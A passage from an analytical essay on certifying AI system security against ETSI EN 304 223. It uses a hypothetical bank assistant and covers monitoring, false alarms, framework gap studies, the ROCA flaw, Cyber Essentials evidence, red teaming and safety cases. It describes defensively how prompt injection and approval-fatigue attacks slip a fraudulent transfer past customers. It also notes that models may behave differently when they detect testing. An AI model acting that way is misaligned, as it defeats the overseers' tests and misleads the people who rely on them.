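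Monitoring can also miss changes outside the system. If researchers publish a new prompt injection method, it won't show up in the bank's logs. The bank should add newly published attacks to its triggers, and someone has to read the research and decide which attacks matter.

#### Thresholds the provider sets

In every assessment path, the party under assessment takes the lead in choosing metrics and thresholds. In the third-party path, the outside body verifies or formally accepts those choices "where applicable", while self-assessment doesn't require an outsider to do so. A provider can also accept a risk instead of reducing it, and ETSI's criteria exclude accepted risks from the assessment. A bank could therefore keep a conformant status even if attackers caused false statements every day, as long as it had accepted that risk.

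The best argument for letting providers set their own thresholds is that they know the system. ETSI also requires a written justification, which an auditor can challenge. This is enough for internal quality control, but for a certificate that outsiders rely on, the certifier should approve every threshold and accepted risk before testing starts, and buyers should be able to see them. ETSI hopes that harmonised standards will supply some quantitative limits, which would further reduce the provider's discretion.

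#### False alarms

Testing more often produces more false alarms. Suppose attacks on the assistant succeed 1% of the time, the bank runs 400 attacks a week, and its alarm goes off if more than 8 succeed. The chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any one week, but the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is about 66%, even if the assistant hasn't changed. With twenty such metrics, staff would see a false alarm roughly every two or three weeks and might start to ignore them.

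The bank can reduce this problem by running one more test of 400 fresh attacks after each alarm and suspending the certificate only if that test also fails. If the two tests are independent, the chance of a false suspension during the year falls to about 2%. If the true attack success rate rises to 4%, the bank will still detect the rise in the first week about 96% of the time. The scheme has to fix this rule in advance and allow only one retest, or the bank could repeat the test until the system passed. The bank should skip the retest when a single event is enough to show a failure, such as the disclosure of a real customer's balance.

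#### Metrics that improve without better security

Developers can tune a filter to a fixed set of attacks. Weekly testing makes this likely even at an honest bank, because the engineers see which attacks succeed and fixing known failures is part of their job.

The certifier can guard against this by keeping a second set of attacks secret and replacing it regularly. If 1% of the known attacks succeed but 6% of the secret ones do, the filter is probably overfitted to the known attacks. The secret set will leak over time because the bank can log whatever the certifier sends. The certifier therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks, which makes the method more expensive when its main advantage is that it is cheap to repeat.

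A bank that wants to cheat could also alter the evidence. Knoblauch and Großmann propose that an auditor check the measurement software, record hashes of its code and settings, and seal it so that later changes are detectable. If the scope or the setup changes, the auditor has to repeat the check. Sealing makes results harder to falsify, but it can't make a badly chosen metric useful. For example, a sealed program could accurately report every week for a year that the assistant resists the same 400 attacks, without ever testing it against new ones.

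## What a pass does and does not show about security

Suppose the bank's assistant passes an assessment against EN 304 223 on 1 June, and the bank tells its customers. They could draw four different conclusions from the news:

| Conclusion | What supports it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The bank and its assistant met the provisions on 1 June | Records, tests and a competent, independent assessor | The assessor misread a provision, sampled too little or had a reason to be lenient |
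| They still meet the provisions today | An unchanged configuration, or new checks after each change | The bank or its supplier has changed something |
| The assistant resists the attacks in the test | Enough attempts by skilled testers | Luck, weak testers, or a filter tuned to the same attacks |
| The assistant is secure | A good argument that the provisions and tests cover what real attackers will do | The standard omits a threat, or an attacker finds a new method |

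A certificate normally states only that the bank met the provisions on the day of the assessment. It may not show that the assistant can withstand attacks, because an assessor who reads "withstand" as a design requirement could pass the assistant without attacking it.

The conclusion that the assistant is secure needs the most additional evidence. An assessor checks a limited list of provisions and attacks, while an attacker needs only one method that works, whether or not it is on the list.

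### Threats the requirements leave out

An assessor who works through a standard will mostly look for the threats its writers had in mind. The ETSI standard recommends that threat modelling address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. It mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, and no provision deals specifically with AI agents that pass work to one another.

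Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe a threat that a standard could easily miss. When software asks people to approve too many actions, they start approving them without looking, and an attacker can slip a dangerous request in among routine ones. The bank's assistant could pass the earlier check that no transfer goes through without the customer's confirmation, even if customers no longer read the confirmation screen.

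General provisions can cover threats nobody listed, but only if the assessor thinks of them. For example, EN 304 223 requires organisations that rely on human oversight to verify the technical measures behind it (5.1.4-3). One assessor could use this provision to ask the bank for evidence that real customers notice a wrong recipient, but another might not think to ask.

Assessors can look for missing threats in public catalogues, though these have gaps too. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems, and EN 304 223 refers to the ATLAS list of mitigations. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS relies on documented attacks and does not fully cover multi-agent systems or attacks that combine text with images or sound. Cisco promotes a competing framework, but a catalogue of documented attacks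 is bound to lag behind new ones.

A buyer also can't easily tell which threats one standard covers and another omits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found no published mapping between EN 304 223, prEN 18282 (a draft European standard) and ISO/IEC 27090 (international guidance on AI security). A bank with a pass under one of them would have to compare the texts itself to see what another would add.

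### Measuring the gaps

Two studies have tried to measure how much AI frameworks leave out. Both found large gaps, but their figures are much less reliable than they look.

#### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examines how well three documents protect organisations that use them as security guidance: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI.

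Five researchers independently read each document line by line. They recorded every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and dropped those they couldn't agree on. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and 1 to 4 for severity. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, and each of these was kept only if at least three experts accepted it.

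The final list had 136 concerns, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit.

The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the number of concerns they rated as high or extremely high risk, which the study calls "unaddressed", by the total number of concerns they found. Threats that a framework handles well are left out of the calculation, so the percentages do not measure what share of known threats the frameworks miss.

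The percentages also don't match the study's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The corrected shares are almost the same, so they don't justify ranking one framework above another. The study's summary table also swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows, although its detailed sections and later results label the two consistently.

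Another of its measures, the Attack Vector Potential Index, is highest for ALTAI, at 0.51. The index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by that cause's share of the total risk score, then adds up the results. It is high when most concerns have the same cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do. A document with a single trivial concern would get the maximum score of 1, so the index doesn't show how exposed an organisation is to attack.

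The study has other limits, some of which Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't check for concerns the researchers had missed, and the experts had time to review only some of the findings. Several of the incidents they use as illustrations, such as the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, happened before any of the three documents existed, so those incidents can't show that following the documents causes harm.

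The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. Sixty of the 136 concerns involve processes that a document doesn't define well enough, and another 33 involve ambiguous wording. The researchers objected to phrases such as "acceptable limits" in the NIST framework and "easily accessible and easy to understand" in the ICO toolkit. The terms "withstand" and "clear and accessible" in EN 304 223 are similarly vague, so the criticism probably applies to that standard too, although the researchers didn't examine it.

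#### The 2026 comparison of sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues measured coverage by starting from a list of threats instead of the text of the frameworks, which is a better method. They wrote a long technical description of systems made up of several AI agents, then used a generative AI model to look for threats to each part. A certified specialist in AI agents reviewed the resulting 1,700 or so candidates, and the final list had 193 threats in nine categories. The researchers scored sixteen frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

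The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all sixteen frameworks, the least covered category was non-determinism, the problem that an agent may act differently each time. Its average score was 1.231, well below the 2 that the researchers considered the minimum. Data leakage was next, at 1.340. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

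The researchers also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. That finding and the 65.3% can't both be correct if they use the same measure, because an overall average can't be higher than every category's average. So the 65.3% probably doesn't mean that OWASP covers about two-thirds of the threats.

The choice of threats also affects the results. The model had to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in NIST's publications. This suits a study of new risks, but it makes older NIST documents likely to score low. A single specialist did the first review, and the literature search for each threat was still under way. The comparison gives assessors a useful list of things to ask about, but it isn't a reliable ranking of frameworks.

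Neither study counted attacks on real systems. A framework could mention every known threat without requiring useful measures against any of them. It could also mention few threats and still prevent most attacks by strictly limiting what an agent can do.

### Good processes and weak systems

Most of the provisions in EN 304 223 concern what organisations do, so a bank can follow them and still build an assistant with weak security. For example, provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they identify, but allows them to take cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" into account. A bank with a high tolerance could analyse a weakness, record its reasons for not addressing it, and still meet that provision.

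A certificate that covers only management shows even less about security. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, doesn't certify the safety or security of any system a certified company runs. It proposes keeping the management audit and adding technical evidence about the system, which seems the right solution.

There is a good argument for process requirements, however. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) recommends a report whose summary argues that benchmarks can't measure AI security. According to the summary, software security had a similar problem, and over thirty years the field moved from attacking finished programs to analysing their code and design, and then to standards based on how companies develop software. The summary says a similar approach should work for AI, but that there still won't be a "security meter".

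This is a good reason to assess processes, particularly where testing is weak, as with unknown backdoors. It does not justify relying on process evidence when a direct test is available, as it is for the lookup tool's permissions.

### Unknown attacks and the ROCA flaw

Even a strong standard and a careful assessor can miss an attack that nobody has discovered. Smartcard chips provide the best-known example.

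Many chips use RSA to protect data and digital signatures. A user's public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. In 2017, researchers found that a software library in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated primes with a structure that made it practical to recover many of the secret keys. They named the flaw ROCA (Return of Coppersmith's Attack).

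According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page by the Czech research group that discovered the flaw, certified devices had contained it since at least 2012. Some had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 5+, a demanding level on a scale from 1 to 7 that indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. RSA's *ROCA* (2017), a security company's commentary, called the flaw subtle but critical. An attacker needed only the public key and enough computing time to exploit it.

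An affected card could still make valid signatures, so a test of whether it worked normally wouldn't have revealed the problem. Such a test wouldn't reveal a backdoor in an AI model either.

Estonia used the flawed chips in its national identity cards. *ROCA* (2017), a post on the personal blog anarc.at, reports that the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft by mid-November.

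ROCA shows that a thorough evaluation can miss a critical flaw for years. Researchers have found other flaws that expose private keys in certified products, including Minerva and TPM-Fail. These cases don't show that certification is useless, because they don't show how often certified chips fail or whether uncertified ones fail more often.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) used software to match Common Criteria certificates with vulnerabilities in a US government database, and identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. That could help scheme owners decide which requirements matter most. But the analysis compares certified products with one another, so it can't show how much certification itself helps. Researchers also examine some products more closely than others, so a product with few known flaws may have had little scrutiny.

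Certified products can fail because of problems in the evaluation as well as new attacks. *SoK* (2026), by an author with experience in an American testing laboratory, describes nine classes of failure within Common Criteria evaluations. It also warns that evaluating one fixed configuration at one point in time is poorly suited to AI components and products that change continuously.

No method can test for an attack nobody has imagined, but a standard can still prepare organisations to respond to one. EN 304 223 requires a way for outsiders to report flaws (5.2.2-4) and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). Infineon worked with the researchers who found the ROCA flaw, and eeNews Europe's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability* reported that the company had updated the function and had it re-evaluated, and that certification was under way.

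Certificates could also help identify products affected by a vulnerability, but only if they list components clearly. Janovsky and colleagues found it hard to tell which certified products one affected, because the documents were unstructured and the links between products unclear. If a hosted model turns out to have a serious flaw, thirty banks may need to know within hours whether their assistants use it. Each assistant's certificate should therefore name the model and version in a form that software can search.

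Even if a test is conducted honestly, a pass on known attacks may not predict how the assistant will behave in use. Developers may have tuned it to those attacks, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Secret attacks that resemble ordinary use can reduce both problems.

### Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

The most useful evidence would show whether organisations suffer less harm after certification. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme for ordinary cyber security comes closest to providing it. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself on five areas of technical control, and someone else verifies the assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. A certificate lasts one year.

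The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), surveyed 606 current or former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never joined. It also cites a 2022 insurance comparison in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate.

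British officials have treated these figures as proof that the scheme works. The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said in a 2024 speech that the government could now prove this. A later government press release repeated the 92% figure with the words "proving it works".

The figures don't prove that certification reduces claims, because organisations choose whether to get certified and careful ones may be more likely to do so. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year, careless firms make 10, and the certificate has no effect on either. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified firms are, the certified group will make 1.9 claims per 100 firms, 79% fewer than the uncertified group's 9.1.

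Such an effect could be large in the real scheme. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. The users in DSIT's survey thought they would be highly likely to have adopted the controls without the certificate. They may be overconfident, but if they are right, the certificate caused few of the improvements.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents. A firm may not notice an attack, may absorb a small loss itself, or may forget that it has free insurance. Forgetting would lower claims among certified firms in particular.

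Evidence from supply chains is weaker. Clark also said that organisations have fewer incidents involving outside firms if they require those firms to have the certificate. In the evaluation published that day, only 8% of users had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too hard to tell. Clark may have had other data.

Some evidence still suggests that the scheme helps. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is evidence for the controls themselves, but a certified firm may apply them imperfectly, and an attacker may exploit one of the remaining vulnerabilities. Some users also told interviewers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

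This evidence makes a benefit likely but leaves its size unknown. Government contracts could help researchers learn more, because 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because a contract required it. Researchers could compare incidents before and after such a requirement took effect, both at firms that faced it and at similar firms that didn't. Differences in how careful the firms are would then explain less of the result.

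### How far these lessons apply to AI

Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks that use widely available tools. Many measures against these attacks have a definite effect, as when a software update removes the flaw an attacker needs. Some provisions of EN 304 223, such as those on access control, updates and unnecessary permissions, work similarly, so a certified bank will probably have fewer ordinary break-ins through its AI system.

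The evidence applies much less well to prompt injection. No update reliably removes this weakness from a language model, so a scheme that reduces ordinary break-ins by 80% may do little against instructions hidden in a customer's document.

ROCA is more useful as a warning about AI systems than as a measure of their risk. Evaluators had a mathematical account of how an RSA key should protect its owner. They have no comparable account of why a language model should refuse an attack, so undiscovered weaknesses are probably more common in language models. However, a bank can change an AI assistant's filter or switch off a tool in minutes, while Estonia had to update ID cards that people carried.

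AI security certificates are too new to expect good data on their outcomes. EN 304 223 is less than a year old, and HITRUST's AI security certification dates only from late 2024. The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials can't substitute for data on AI certificates. Even a large difference in incidents between certified and uncertified systems would be hard to interpret until researchers had enough similar systems to compare.

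Researchers would also need to find the incidents. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during tests hadn't noticed anything, so a study based on insurance claims or public reports would have missed those cases. A better study would record each system's users, permissions and attack attempts as well as its confirmed incidents. Otherwise, an assistant that only gives opening hours could look safer than one that moves money for millions of customers, only because attackers have less reason to target it.

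### Why assessment is still worthwhile

An assessment can be useful without proving that a system is secure, for example by establishing a minimum level of protection. An assessor can find serious problems without a new kind of attack, such as an assistant that can open every customer's account or the lack of a recovery plan. Organisations that hold another certificate can still have basic gaps. In DSIT's survey, 42% of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls.

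Organisations can also treat a minimum standard as a target. For example, a bank may cancel an expensive red-team exercise it had planned once it has a certificate. Cyber Essentials offers some evidence against this, because 76% of its users reported taking preventive action beyond its controls. But that figure is self-reported, and firms that join voluntarily may have planned the extra work anyway.

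Assessment also makes comparisons easier. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends a common structure for evidence, with an index, a table linking each item to a legal provision, and a log of later changes. An assessor could then find the same information in every supplier's file. Among Cyber Essentials users, 48% said they saved time on checks when a potential supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% said the same of the Plus certificate.

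Buyers can use passes to make comparisons only if the standard answers the right questions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists three: which components need protection, which threats they face, and how much protection is adequate in each setting. EN 304 223 mostly does not settle how much protection is adequate. If two banks have both passed, buyers can compare their inventories and incident plans, but they can compare the banks' resistance to attack only if the assessors used similar tests.

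The documents that an assessment requires are useful even if no customer reads them. After an attack, for example, the bank can use its logs to find out which accounts the assistant opened. The drawback is the cost, especially for a small firm whose assistant has little access to anything valuable.

A published standard can also make responsibility clearer. Suppose an attacker uses an unnecessary permission to steal data about a bank's customers. An injured customer could cite the provision on permissions in EN 304 223 as evidence of what a careful bank should have done. A false statement of conformity could also give a business customer a claim under its contract. The effect depends on the law and the contract, though, and the bank might use its pass to argue that it took reasonable care. Courts should look at what the assessor checked before giving that argument much weight.

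### Red teaming and safety cases

Open-ended red teaming and safety cases can fill some of the gaps that a conformance assessment leaves. In open-ended red teaming, testers pursue an attacker's goal without limiting themselves to a standard's provisions. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

| | Conformance assessment | Open-ended red teaming | Safety case |
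|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Published provisions | An attacker's goal | A claim about the system in a particular setting |
| Main strength | Covers the same points for every supplier | Can find threats that nobody listed | Shows why the evidence should be enough |
| Main weakness | Can miss threats outside the provisions | Depends on the team's skill and time | Can persuade readers despite a false assumption |
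| Comparing suppliers | Fairly easy if assessors use the same method | Hard, because teams try different attacks | Hard, because each argument is different |

Conformance assessment, red teaming and a safety case could together address the problem of customers who approve transfers without reading them. A conformance assessor confirms that every transfer requires approval. A red team then has the bank's assistant send a test customer nine genuine requests followed by a fraudulent one, and the customer approves all ten. The bank's safety case relied on customers noticing a wrong recipient, so the bank has to change either the confirmation screen or the claim that transfers are safe. If other banks have the same problem, ETSI can add a provision to the standard.

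A red team can't replace the assessor, because it might spend two weeks on the transfer tool and never check whether the bank has a recovery plan or knows where its training data came from. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats standards as a source of minimum expectations for red teaming. Those expectations are a sensible starting point, but a team that tests only them loses its main advantage, which is the freedom to look for weaknesses the standard doesn't cover.

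A safety case sets out the argument for why a system that passes its tests is secure. The bank would have to explain why 800 failed attacks are enough, which attackers it has in mind, and what happens if the filter fails. Reviewers could then challenge each assumption. But the bank would usually write the case itself and want it to succeed, so an independent reviewer should look for missing threats as well as faulty reasoning.

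Safety cases also take a lot of work to write and review. *Affirmative safety* (2024) limits its related approach to high-risk, advanced AI, whereas NIST's framework also covers smaller models and systems with less impact. A similar division makes sense for security. A shop whose assistant only gives opening hours could reasonably stop at a basic conformance assessment, while a bank whose assistant can transfer money should also pay for a red team and write a safety case.
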